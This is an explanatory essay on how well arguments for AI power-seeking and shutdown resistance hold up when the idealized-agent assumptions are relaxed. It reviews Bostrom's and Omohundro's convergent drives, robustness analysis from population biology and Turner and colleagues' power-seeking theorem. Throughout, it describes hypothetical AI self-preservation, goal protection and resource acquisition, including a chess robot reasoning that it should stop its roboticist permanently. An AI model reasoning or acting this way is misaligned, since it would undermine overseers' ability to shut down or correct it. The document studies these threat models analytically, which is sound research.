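# Robustness of AI risk conclusions when the assumption of an idealized agent is relaxed

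## The idealized agent behind arguments about AI risk

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity concern *agents*, which are systems that have goals, form beliefs about the world and act in whatever way they expect will best achieve those goals. The classic arguments are about an *idealized agent*, one with fixed goals, an unlimited ability to plan and perfectly coherent choices. Their conclusion is that such an agent will tend to seek power and resist shutdown, almost whatever its goals are. No existing machine or human fits this description. The classic arguments leave largely open how much of the conclusion applies to agents that change their goals, look only a few steps ahead or choose inconsistently.

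### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known illustration comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It describes a *superintelligence*, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its programmers meant well but made a mistake in designing its goals. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

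The machine uses ordinary reasoning from ends to means. Steel and electricity make more paperclips possible, so it has a reason to acquire them. People control most of the steel and electricity, so it has a reason to gain influence over people or to get around them. It can't make paperclips if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep people away from the switch. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to calculate decimals of pi or count grains of sand, two other examples from Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*, because no step relies on anything special about paperclips.

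### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's convergent means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the general case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in the proceedings of a February 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He expected a goal-seeking system to model its own workings and improve itself. It would also make its goals explicit as a *utility function*, a rule that scores how desirable outcomes are, and choose more like a rational economic agent. It would protect that function from modification, its measurements of success from corruption, and itself from harm. It would also acquire resources and use them efficiently.

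Omohundro's recurring example is a robot that plays chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) argues that the robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because it can't play chess once unplugged. If it believes that the roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, since a goal about chess includes no objection to murder. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) later reduced the shutdown argument to the claim that if the goal is good chess, and shutdown means no chess, then the robot should try to avoid shutdown.

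Bostrom's 2012 paper sets out two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any *final goal*, meaning a goal the agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a very intelligent machine could still have making paperclips as its final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed five such means, and Omohundro's chess robot illustrates all five.

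| Convergent means | Reason given by Bostrom | Chess robot of Omohundro |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists later can act to further a goal that reaches into the future | Prevents its own unplugging |
| Goal-content integrity | An agent that keeps its present goal will go on working for it | Resists a change that would make it play checkers too, since it would then play less chess |
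| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | Redesigns itself to remove irrationalities |
| Technological perfection | Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values | Makes its chess search more efficient |
| Resource acquisition | Matter, energy and computation serve almost any project | Seeks computing power, and money for chess books and tutors |

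Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He pointed out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal among people in modern societies, yet nobody has a drive to do it. He also attached conditions to the goals on his list. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more knowledge of its own. A program that can copy itself may place little value on any one copy, as long as something continues to pursue its goal. Bostrom thought that keeping the goal is more fundamental than survival for such an agent.

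### States, rewards and expected utility

Later researchers restated these arguments in mathematical form, using terms that can be illustrated with a robot that fetches coffee in an office. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the robot being in the hall with an empty cup. An *action* is something the robot can do in that state, such as rolling to the kitchen. Actions can have uncertain results. For example, rolling might get the robot to the kitchen nine times in ten and otherwise leave it stuck on the carpet. A *Markov decision process* is a model made up of states, actions and these probabilities, in which the agent acts step by step. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, such as rolling to the kitchen when it is in the hall and filling the cup when it is in the kitchen.

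A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. For this robot, it might assign 1 to the state where the coffee is on the desk and 0 to every other state. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is three steps away counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73. With γ = 0.1, it counts as 0.001, which makes the robot very short-sighted.

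The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose coffee is worth 1, tea 0.6 and an empty cup 0, and the coffee machine works 80% of the time. Trying the coffee machine then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, while choosing tea, which is always available, has an expected utility of 0.6. An *expected utility maximizer* always picks the option with the highest expected utility, so it tries the coffee machine.

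### Where the three idealizations enter

Discussion of the idealized agent has spread beyond philosophy. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", a long essay warning about AI's risks. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, called it a must-read. Despite his warnings, Amodei questioned the classic picture of an idealized agent. In a passage quoted in the online discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology*, he called it a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", and wrote that practice had diverged from this simple theoretical model. His phrase combines several idealizations that play separate roles in the argument.

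*Fixed goals* give an agent a reason to survive, because its future self will pursue its present aims. A paperclip maximizer has a reason to preserve itself if it will still be making paperclips tomorrow. If it expected to become a stamp collector, its survival would produce stamps instead, and the argument that wanting paperclips gives it a reason to survive would be much weaker. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) explicitly assumes that agents are certain that their utilities will not change and that they will go on maximizing expected utility.

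Omohundro and Bostrom treated goal stability partly as a conclusion of their arguments. Bostrom reasoned in 2003 that an agent judges its options by its current goals, and that adopting a new top goal would normally make it less likely to achieve the old one. This gives the agent a reason to protect its goals, but does not guarantee that it can protect them from people who retrain it or from drift it fails to notice. Both writers also allowed exceptions. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, described an agent that adds a taste for retribution to its utility function and reveals the change to deter attackers. Humans also have competing desires and ideals and may have no identifiable top goal, in which case Bostrom's 2003 argument need not apply to them.

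*Unlimited planning* covers both how far ahead the agent looks and how well it searches among possible plans. Bostrom's case for self-preservation begins with a final goal that "extends some way into the future". Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) observed in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that a robot sent for coffee needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, so they focused on goals that span long periods and large scales. Search matters because an agent cannot use a means it never finds. A chess program that examines only board positions has no representation of its power cable, so it cannot plan to protect it. Bostrom therefore tied his prediction to ability, arguing that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the means that would serve its goals.

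*Perfect coherence* means that all the agent's preferences and choices fit the maximization of one utility function. Omohundro's example of incoherence is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, using up time and fuel without ending up better off. The argument relies on coherence when comparing the agent's options, because a single utility function ranks every pair of them, including "leave the switch alone" and "disable the switch". Coherence also makes the agent act on differences that a person would ignore. Bostrom considered an expected utility maximizer with the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to check the count again and again, with ever smaller gains in confidence. Unless checking has a downside or something better turns up, it never has a reason to stop, whereas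 an agent satisfied with "probably 32" would stop. Whether capable agents must become coherent in this sense is disputed. Omohundro expected self-improvement to push them that way, and Tarsney is sceptical of arguments for that view.

### What the world has to supply

Arguments that an idealized agent would seek power also assume that its surroundings offer power worth seeking, and this assumption can fail even when all three idealizations hold. Bostrom's picture of unlimited expansion relies on mature technology, above all self-reproducing space probes, which would let an agent claim a large part of the universe with one successful launch. He wrote that an agent without such technology may find that acquiring more resources is not worth the investment. An agent that arrives after competitors have taken everything within reach may have nothing left to acquire. Tarsney similarly argues that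 most expected utility maximizers would be tempted by near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. But the same theory predicts much less power-seeking in a crowded world like the present one, where pursuing power is risky and closes off attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life.

Shutdown resistance depends on an agent's circumstances as well as its goals. Someone must be able to switch the agent off, and the agent must be able to do something that changes the odds of being switched off. If nothing it does can affect the switch, it cannot resist, however determined it is to maximize paperclips.

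### The two conclusions under test

*Power-seeking* means acting to gain or keep power, where power is roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals or outcomes, though formal definitions differ in detail. *Shutdown resistance* means acting to avoid or prevent being switched off. The two are related because a running agent can usually still choose to do nothing, but it also has many other options that shutdown would remove. Tarsney therefore treats survival as one form of power. In practice, however, a system might gather resources and still accept shutdown, or resist shutdown without seeking any other form of power. Inferring catastrophe from either behavior requires further premises about the agent's capabilities and the harm it would do.

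Both conclusions also come in a weaker form, that most goals favour an action, and a stronger form, that a particular agent will take it. Suppose that 90 out of 100 possible goals favour disabling the off switch. A machine whose goal is drawn at random from the hundred will then probably resist being switched off, but we can infer very little from this about a machine whose designers deliberately chose one of the other ten. Tarsney's results, which concern agents with randomly generated goals, are mostly of the weaker kind. On the loosest of his four definitions of power, such an agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the alternative. On two others, it is more likely to choose the more powerful position, but not certain to. The strictest definition requires that position to widen the agent's options in every direction. The agent then chooses it with probability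 1, but Tarsney concedes that real choices will rarely if ever take that form. He offers no argument that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random draws, and he notes that an agent might have an aversion to power-seeking strong enough to outweigh its usefulness.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a related distinction in *AI prediction case study 5*. They found strong support in Omohundro's paper for the claim that a generic AI design *could* end up with the drives, but judged that extra assumptions are needed to show that it *very likely would*. As a test, they looked at humans. If an AI could have any human motivation, then humans should show the drives too, yet few people work at becoming more rational and many turn their backs on high-powered careers. One reader replied that a goal-directed agent would do exactly this, giving up a useful means for something valued in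 itself. This is a good reply to some of the examples, but it also makes the drives harder to observe, because almost any failure to seek power can then count as a trade for something else. Armstrong et al. proposed reading Omohundro's agent as a simplified model, like the supply and demand curves of economics. Designers could then explain how and why a particular AI would depart from the model, and judge whether the departure makes it safer.

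## Robustness analysis and what it can establish

If the idealized agent is a simplified model, some of its predictions may result from the simplifications alone. Population biologists faced the same problem in the 1960s. They had no exact theory of complex systems such as ecosystems, so they used several simple models, all partly false. In his 1966 paper *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, the biologist Richard Levins proposed deciding which predictions to trust by treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models give similar results, the shared result depends relatively little on the details of any one model. Levins summed up the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" and called such a result a robust theorem.

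In 1981 the philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea to measurements and other ways of finding things out. On his account, something is robust if it stays the same across several derivations that are at least partly independent (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, *Robustness analysis*, 2023). He also warned of "illusory robustness", which arises when researchers assume without good evidence that their methods are independent.

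### The predator-prey example

Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, set out the method in four steps:

1. Look for a result that a varied group of models all share.
2. Find the structure that the models have in common and that produces the result.
3. Join the two in a conditional claim about the world, the *robust theorem*. It has the form "other things being equal, if this structure is present, this result will follow".
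4. Vary the situation further to learn what breaks the connection.

His example is a family of models of predators and their prey. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently developed the simplest one in the 1920s:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey and P the number of predators, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which these numbers change. Prey multiply at rate r, predators catch them at a rate set by a, each prey caught adds b new predators, and predators die at rate m. Suppose r = 1, a = 0.1, ab = 0.01 and m = 0.5. The prey hold steady when 1 = 0.1P, which gives 10 predators. The predators hold steady when 0.01V = 0.5, which gives 50 prey. The populations in this model normally go up and down forever, but they average 50 prey and 10 predators over time.

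Now suppose a poison kills both species at a rate of 0.1. The prey's growth rate falls to 0.9, so the average number of predators falls to 9. The predators' death rate rises to 0.6. In this model that rate determines the average number of prey, which rises to 60 even though the poison also kills prey. The number of prey per predator rises from 5 to about 6.7. Ecologists call this effect of a general poison the Volterra principle.

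The model assumes that prey never run short of food. Weisberg first drops this assumption by making prey growth slow as the prey population approaches a maximum, K. If K is 200, the averages are 50 prey and 7.5 predators without the poison, and 60 prey and 6 predators with it. The Volterra principle therefore holds in the new model, although the populations now settle at steady numbers instead of oscillating endlessly. Weisberg then adds a limit on how fast one predator can catch prey. This makes the equations much harder to analyze, but the principle still holds.

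In 2008, Weisberg and Kenneth Reisman changed the model more radically by simulating individual animals instead of population totals, and again found the Volterra principle. Houkes and his co-authors, who describe this work, call it a test of *representational* robustness because it changes the model's whole framework. Adding a food limit tests *structural* robustness, and changing K from 200 to 500 would test *parameter* robustness.

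The structure behind the result is that the prey's growth rate mostly controls the number of predators, while the predators' death rate mostly controls the number of prey. Weisberg's robust theorem is that, other things being equal, a general poison will increase the number of prey and reduce the number of predators wherever this structure holds.

A further change to the simplest model shows the limits of the theorem. Suppose that predators also kill one another, so that each predator's death rate rises by 0.2 for every predator alive. Without the poison, there are 250 prey and 10 predators. With it, there are 240 prey and 9 predators. The poison reduces the number of predators, which lowers each predator's death rate from fighting by more than the poison raises it. The number of prey per predator still rises, from 25 to about 26.7, but the total number of prey now falls.

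### Whether agreement among false models is evidence

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized Levins's proposal in 1993. If researchers know that at least one model in the group is true, a result that follows from every model must be true. If they know that all the models are false, or don't know whether any of them is true, the models' agreement proves nothing. Biologists use robustness analysis because all their models are idealized, so they hardly ever know that one of them is true. Orzack and Sober concluded that Levins was trying to confirm claims about nature without observing it.

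Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that Orzack and Sober's logic treats a partly true model as simply false. He divided each model into a common core, C, and a variable part, V, that differs between models. If C implies a result R when combined with each V, and the Vs cover every admissible possibility, then C alone implies R. For example, if the Volterra principle follows both when food limits the prey and when it doesn't, we need not know which is the case. In practice the variable parts rarely cover every possibility. Levins thought that a wide enough range could still support the claim that C *usually* implies R, which he called unexciting as mathematics but possibly good biology. He also denied that the method does without observation, since biologists use observation to choose the core and the plausible variations, and later to test the predictions.

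Weisberg conceded more to the critics. In his view, robustness analysis identifies hypotheses but does not confirm them. Confidence in a robust theorem comes from earlier evidence that the mathematics can represent the subject, which he calls *low-level confirmation*. Ecologists have good reason to think equations of this type can describe populations, so they can expect most consequences of the equations to hold wherever the equations apply. To apply the theorem to a particular lake, they still need evidence that the lake has the structure the models share and that nothing else interferes.

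Bycroft objected in *Going Outside the Model* (2010) that both replies missed the main criticism. He read Orzack and Sober as worrying less about missing data than about how anyone could ensure that the models are independent.

The philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni tried to answer this worry in 2010. They separated a model's *substantial assumptions*, which describe the causal mechanism under study, from two sorts of idealization. A *Galilean assumption* leaves out a factor that might interfere, such as a shortage of food for the prey. A *tractability assumption*, such as that a predator's catch rises in exact proportion to the number of prey, serves only to make the mathematics manageable. If a result disappears when researchers drop a Galilean assumption, the omitted factor may matter, but if it disappears when they replace a tractability assumption, the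 result may be an artefact of the mathematics. Kuorikoski and his co-authors therefore compared models that differ only in their tractability assumptions. They argued that agreement between these models should raise our confidence that the core mechanism produces the result, as long as there is no reason to expect the tractability assumptions to cause the same error.

Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that such reasoning is appealing because it resembles comparing readings from several measuring instruments. In her example, a person steps on several scales from different manufacturers, and all of them show 300 pounds. Suppose that each of three scales has a one in ten chance of wrongly showing that figure. The chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand if their faults are unrelated, but it could be as high as one in ten if they all contain the same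 faulty part. Working scales agree because the person's weight causes every reading, whereas no comparable process connects the fate of real prey to the solution of an equation.

Harris's main objection is that the 2010 argument needs the models' results to be probabilistically independent of each other, given the facts about the real world, and they are not. Suppose we know that a poison helped the prey in some lake, but not why. If we then learn that one predator-prey model gives the same result, we should be more confident that a second model will too, because both make the same assumption about how predators and prey affect each other. Robustness analysis only works if the models share this core assumption. Harris also considers a repaired argument, which needs the results to be independent only once we know whether the core really causes the result. She finds it more plausible at first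 sight, but concludes that it also fails in most if not all cases.

This criticism doesn't refute Levins's logical point. Adding many different assumptions to a core is still a good way to learn what the core implies, even if it can't show that the core is true of anything. The theorems about AI and power are a family of related models, so we can't treat their agreement as agreement between independent measurements.

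### A procedure for AI risk

To apply the method to AI risk, we start with the idealized agent and one precisely stated conclusion, such as "most goals favour avoiding shutdown". We then drop one idealization, hold the other assumptions fixed and work out what happens to the conclusion. The predator-prey models include an example of each of the four possible outcomes.

| Verdict | What happens to the conclusion | Predator-prey example |
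|---|---|---|
| Survives | It still follows, in about the same strength | The poison raises the prey from 50 to 60 whether or not food is limited |
| Weakens | It follows only in a lesser form, for fewer cases or with lower probability | When predators kill one another, prey gain relative to predators but fall in number |
| Fails | It no longer follows | The populations stop oscillating forever once food is limited |
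| Grows stronger | It follows for more cases, with higher probability or by a larger margin | The poison raises the number of prey per predator by 50% when food is limited, against 33% when it isn't |

Limited food appears under three different verdicts because each verdict applies to one conclusion, not to the whole model. Similarly, the conclusion that an agent seeks power might still hold after a change that removes the conclusion that it resists shutdown.

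A verdict can also depend on what replaces the idealization. If an agent's goals aren't fixed, they might drift at random or change whenever its developers retrain it, or the agent might foresee a change and try to prevent it. An agent with limited planning might look only ten steps ahead, or it might look far ahead but consider only a few plans.

"Fails" means that the argument no longer supports the conclusion. The agent could still resist shutdown for another reason, such as having learned to do so in training. A failure can still be informative. Houkes and his co-authors discuss Kevin Zollman's model of how scientists learn from each other through social networks. Several models of a different type reproduced its results, but one based on exchanges of arguments did not. The researchers who built that model could then identify the assumptions responsible and say more exactly where the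 earlier results apply. If shutdown resistance similarly disappeared in agents that plan fewer than ten steps ahead, planning depth would be worth measuring in real systems.

Dropping one idealization at a time can miss interactions. Suppose an agent loses 0.3 by disabling its off switch but can then collect a reward of 1 later. If the agent is short-sighted and values the delayed reward at half, the reward is worth 0.5 to it, so it still resists shutdown. The same is true if the agent is patient but has an even chance of losing interest in the reward before it arrives. But if both conditions hold, the expected value falls to 0.25, and the agent no longer has reason to resist. Interactions can also restore a result. Limited food alone ends the oscillation in the predator-prey model, but Weisberg notes that lasting cycles occur in the model that also limits how fast predators can catch prey.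 Real AI systems depart from the idealized agent in several ways at once, so the results of testing each departure separately can't simply be combined.

Even a conclusion that survives every change may be modest. Levins pointed out that scientists can use a theoretical result to predict a particular case, to say what happens if nothing else interferes, or only to identify which way some process pushes. A robust theorem about shutdown resistance could show that having a goal pushes an agent towards staying on, while leaving open whether its training pushes harder the other way.

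### The idealized agent as a limiting case

One defence of assuming an idealized agent is that it is a sensible place to start. Ideal agents are easier to analyze than flawed ones, and once we know why an ideal agent would seek power, we can ask whether the same reasons apply to an agent that makes mistakes. Another defence is that future systems may come closer to the ideal than present ones. The opposing view is that real agents differ in kind from ideal ones, so studying ideal agents misleads us about real ones.

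Alex Turner and Richard Ngo debated this in the comments on *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, a page of brief notes on the Alignment Forum. Turner has proved theorems about power-seeking, and Ngo co-authored the 2022 paper that discussed the coffee robot. Ngo had questioned the claim that "most" utility functions lead to instrumental convergence. He imagined an agent that takes many of its actions at random. We could describe it as maximizing some utility function, but only an extremely complex one. Daniel Filan objected that randomness is itself complicated, but he accepted that an agent with a short program for generating random-looking numbers would not fit a utility function with the usual instrumental goals.

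Another participant, Vaniver, distinguished two ideas that discussions of utility often confuse. In the first, an agent actually pursues the consequences that a simple utility function ranks highest, though Vaniver thought it quite possible that no physical agent strictly does this. In the second, an observer constructs a complicated function afterwards to match whatever the agent does. Some function of the second kind fits any behavior, so we can't infer from such a fit whether an agent will seek power.

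Turner said he had mostly been discussing *optimal policies*, which collect the most reward possible. Ngo replied that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. He wrote that a human with the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproducing would probably be born knowing an enormous amount, but that this is irrelevant to predicting what actual humans do.

Turner disagreed, pointing out that developers often train agents with algorithms that provably converge on the optimal policy. He conceded that the proofs he knew of covered only "tabular" methods, which store a separate entry for every state and which nobody uses for serious applications. He also compared his approach to the physicist's joke about a spherical cow, since it is better to start with a sphere and then ask which differences from a real cow matter than to refuse to think about spheres.

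Ngo answered that almost none of the important convergence results hold for approximate methods such as neural networks. He added that he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world. He argued that an optimal policy in a table is a "cheat sheet" and resembles skill only in very simple cases. He also thought Turner had given the cow infinite mass, which made it a black hole swallowing the hill rather than a cow rolling down it.

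Turner then offered an argument that does not need optimal agents. He could predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov would not let him win in two moves, even though he could not predict how Kasparov would open the game. Similarly, if most goals are easier to achieve by staying on, a reasonably intelligent agent should be able to notice this without finding the best possible plan. Ngo replied that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward function used to train it, and that training might much more readily produce agents that follow rules than agents that pursue outcomes. Turner agreed that this was important, but remained highly skeptical that the idealized theory made people reason worse.

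In a later comment on the thread, he told Ngo that he had been "very wrong to disagree" about optimal policies, and that not listening had made his work much less impactful. He still thought the power-seeking theorems were interesting, but as results about utility functions that an agent might use internally when it plans. He thus gave up optimal policies as a description of trained systems. His Kasparov argument is largely unaffected, because it requires only an agent that has goals and is fairly good at pursuing them.

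Whether the limiting-case defence works for a given conclusion depends on what happens close to the limit, and an example from Levins's 1993 reply shows how much can change there. A population that follows dN/dt = rN grows forever. If crowding slows its growth even slightly, so that dN/dt = rN − 0.001N², it stops growing at 1,000 when r = 1. At a population of 10, the two equations give nearly the same growth, 10 and 9.9 per unit of time. The simple equation therefore works well for a small population, and Levins noted that bacteriologists use it for that phase, but it is completely wrong about where growth ends.

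An agent that picks its best option 99% of the time may behave almost like an ideal agent for a while but very differently in the long run, and mathematics can help work out when its behaviour diverges. Ngo's rule-follower is a harder case for defenders of the idealization. It leaves its off switch alone because it has learned never to touch it, so it is not a slightly inaccurate maximizer, and better planning would not by itself give it a reason to resist shutdown.

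## The power-seeking theorem for optimal agents

The procedure starts from a theorem about an agent that meets all three idealizations. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves such a theorem. Its agent acts in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, always knows which state it is in, and follows an optimal policy for one unchanging reward function, which can assign any number to any state. The main result is that in many environments with an off switch, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

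### The shutdown example

*The shutdown example* is a small decision problem that contains most of the ideas in the proof. An agent in a starting state can either shut down, which takes it to a state called Off, where it stays forever, or continue to a junction. From the junction, it must move at the next step to one of three final states, A, B or C, where it stays forever. The agent collects a state's reward at every step it spends there, and each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

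Off has a reward like any other state, even though the machine is no longer running. The reward only represents how well being off fits the goal. For instance, Off might have a high reward if the goal is to save electricity.

Suppose the agent is undiscounted (γ = 1), so it cares only about its average reward per step over an endless future. The rewards of the starting state and the junction make no difference, because the agent spends only one step in each. The agent compares Off with the best of A, B and C. These four states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutting down is optimal for 1/4 of goals and continuing for 3/4.

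With n final states beyond the junction, continuing is optimal for n/(n + 1) of goals. That is half of them when n = 1, 90% when n = 9 and 99% when n = 99. Continuing is optimal for more goals because the junction leads to several final states and shutdown is only one, not because anything in the model makes shutdown bad in itself.

### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues turn the ability to achieve a range of goals into a formula. For a single goal R, let V*(s, γ) be the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ per step. A natural first measure of the power of s is the average of this total over many possible goals. Turner and colleagues make two changes to it and call the result POWER:

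POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here E stands for the average over goals. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward of the present state, because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next, so R(s) reflects no control over the future. The definition then multiplies the result by (1 − γ)/γ because total reward grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, a reward of 0.5 at every step adds up to 5 when γ = 0.9 and to 50 when γ = 0.99. Subtracting the first 0.5 and rescaling gives 0.5 in both cases. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the reward per future step, and we can compare it between patient and impatient agents.

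In the shutdown example, Off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward. The junction has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three random rewards. An action *seeks more POWER* than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. Continuing therefore seeks more POWER than shutting down.

The junction's POWER and the share of goals for which continuing is optimal are both 3/4. They are equal only because the rewards are uniform between 0 and 1. If we double every reward, the junction's POWER rises to 1.5, but continuing is still optimal for 3/4 of goals.

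The formula also assumes that the agent finds the best policy for every goal. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which a person picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be wrong to say that the person has the power to win the lottery.

### When one set of options contains a copy of another

Turner and colleagues use *visit distributions* to compare what an agent can do from different states. A visit distribution lists how often a policy takes the agent to each state, with later visits discounted. In the shutdown example with γ = 0.9, shutting down gives 1 visit to the starting state and 9 discounted visits to Off. Continuing to A gives 1 visit to the starting state, 0.9 to the junction and 8.1 to A. The value of a policy is the sum of each state's discounted visits multiplied by its reward. The visit distributions available to an agent therefore contain everything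 needed to compare its options under any reward function.

The proofs can ignore options that are never the single best one for any goal. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two states has no need to alternate between them, because staying in the better one is at least as good.

One set of options *contains a copy of* another if we can swap pairs of states so that every option in the second set turns into an option in the first. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go left or right, into one of two small regions that it can't leave. The right-hand region has an entrance and two corners, and the agent can stay in either corner or move between them. The left-hand region is the same, except that the agent can't stay in the upper corner and has to go back to the lower one. Swapping each place on the left with its counterpart on the right turns everything the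 agent could do on the left into something it can do on the right. The reverse is not true, because only the right-hand region lets the agent stay in the upper corner. Turner and colleagues prove that most goals favour going right, whatever the discount factor.

Many pairs of options don't match up in this way, so the theorem doesn't compare them. Tarsney similarly warns that we can't always rank options by power.

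The shutdown example fails the test when γ is below 1. Every route to A, B or C passes through the junction and the route to Off does not, so no swap can turn one into the other. The problem disappears for an undiscounted agent. For this case, Turner and colleagues replace visit distributions with *recurrent state distributions*, which record the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. One step at the junction is a zero share of an endless future, so the long-run options are "always Off", "always A", "always B" and "always C". Swapping Off with A turns "always Off" into "always A".

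### What "most goals" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so counting them requires care. Which state has more POWER also depends on the goals we average over. If the only possible goal gives a reward of 1 to Off and 0 to every other state, Off has a POWER of 1 and the junction has a POWER of 0.

Turner and colleagues deal with this by counting within families of related goals. The *orbit* of a goal contains every goal that can be made by swapping its rewards among the states. If the six states in the shutdown example have six different rewards, the orbit contains 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 goals. An undiscounted agent shuts down for 180 of these goals and continues for the other 540.

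*Most* goals favour one action over another if, in every orbit, at least as many goals strictly favour the first action as strictly favour the second. This is weaker than the everyday meaning, because an even split is enough and ties don't count for either side. But the condition has to hold in every orbit separately, so no unusual family of goals can be an exception. The definition doesn't require drawing goals at random, since we can start with any single goal and count the goals in its orbit. If we are unsure what the agent's goal is, we can apply the same swaps to our whole probability distribution over goals.

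The count gives every goal in an orbit equal weight, but Turner and colleagues note that some goals may be more likely than others in practice. The count therefore may not predict what a real system will do.

### The proof by swapping rewards

A goal with a reward of 0.9 for Off, 0.5 for state A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C favours shutting down. Swapping the rewards of Off and A gives A the highest reward, so the new goal favours continuing. Swapping the reward of Off with that of B or C also produces a goal that favours continuing.

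| Goal | Off | A | B | C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Shut down |
| Off and A swapped | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Continue to A |
| Off and B swapped | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Continue to B |
| Off and C swapped | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Continue to C |

Swapping just Off and A turns every goal that favours shutting down into one that favours continuing. It never turns two different goals into the same goal, because repeating the swap restores the original. Each goal in the orbit that favours shutting down is therefore matched with its own goal that favours continuing, so the goals that favour shutting down can't be in the majority. The general proof has the same structure. Whenever one set of options contains a copy of another, the swap that produces the copy matches each goal favouring the smaller set with its own goal favouring the larger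 set.

One swap shows only that continuing is better than shutting down for at least half of the goals that don't rank them equally. To get 3/4, we need all three swaps. They produce three different goals, because the best state is A in the first, B in the second and C in the third. Each goal for which shutting down is better is therefore matched with three for which continuing is better. Turner and colleagues ask whether an environment that allows a million such swaps must create stronger incentives than one that allows a single swap, but they don't settle the question.

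### From larger sets of options to shutdown avoidance

The general result for undiscounted agents is Theorem 6.13. It compares two sets of long-run options available from the same state, which we can call the larger and the smaller set, and it has two conditions:

1. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one.
2. No other long-run option that could be the single best one involves any of the states that appear in these two sets.

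If both hold, then for most goals the best long-run option is at least as likely to be in the larger set as in the smaller one. If the larger set also has an option that is outside the copy and is the single best one for some goal, the same claim with the sets reversed is false, so the two sets are not merely tied. Without the second condition, a third option could also pass through A. Swapping the rewards of Off and A would then change that option's value too, and it might become the new best option.

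Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which an agent can stay forever. Suppose that the agent can reach at least two such states with certainty. For any one of them, an optimal undiscounted agent will end up somewhere else under most goals. The smaller set contains just that state, and the larger set contains every other long-run option, so the swap affects no options outside the two sets. If there are three or more such states, the opposite claim is again false.

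The corollary applies equally to Off and A. For 3/4 of goals in the shutdown example, the agent ends up somewhere other than A. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can stand still in the middle of a room. For most goals it won't stay on that spot forever, though it may well cross it on the way to somewhere else. Shutdown differs because the agent can't leave Off once it has entered, so an agent that tends not to end up in Off must tend not to enter it.

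Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but remove the score, so that the goal can be anything. In their example, the player dies immediately by going left but can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score. Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state with no exit, in which case most reward functions also favour avoiding shutdown.

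The proof covers γ = 1. POWER changes continuously with the discount factor, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. How often that action is optimal at lower discount factors depends on factors along the path, such as the reward at the junction.

### When seeking power is a detour

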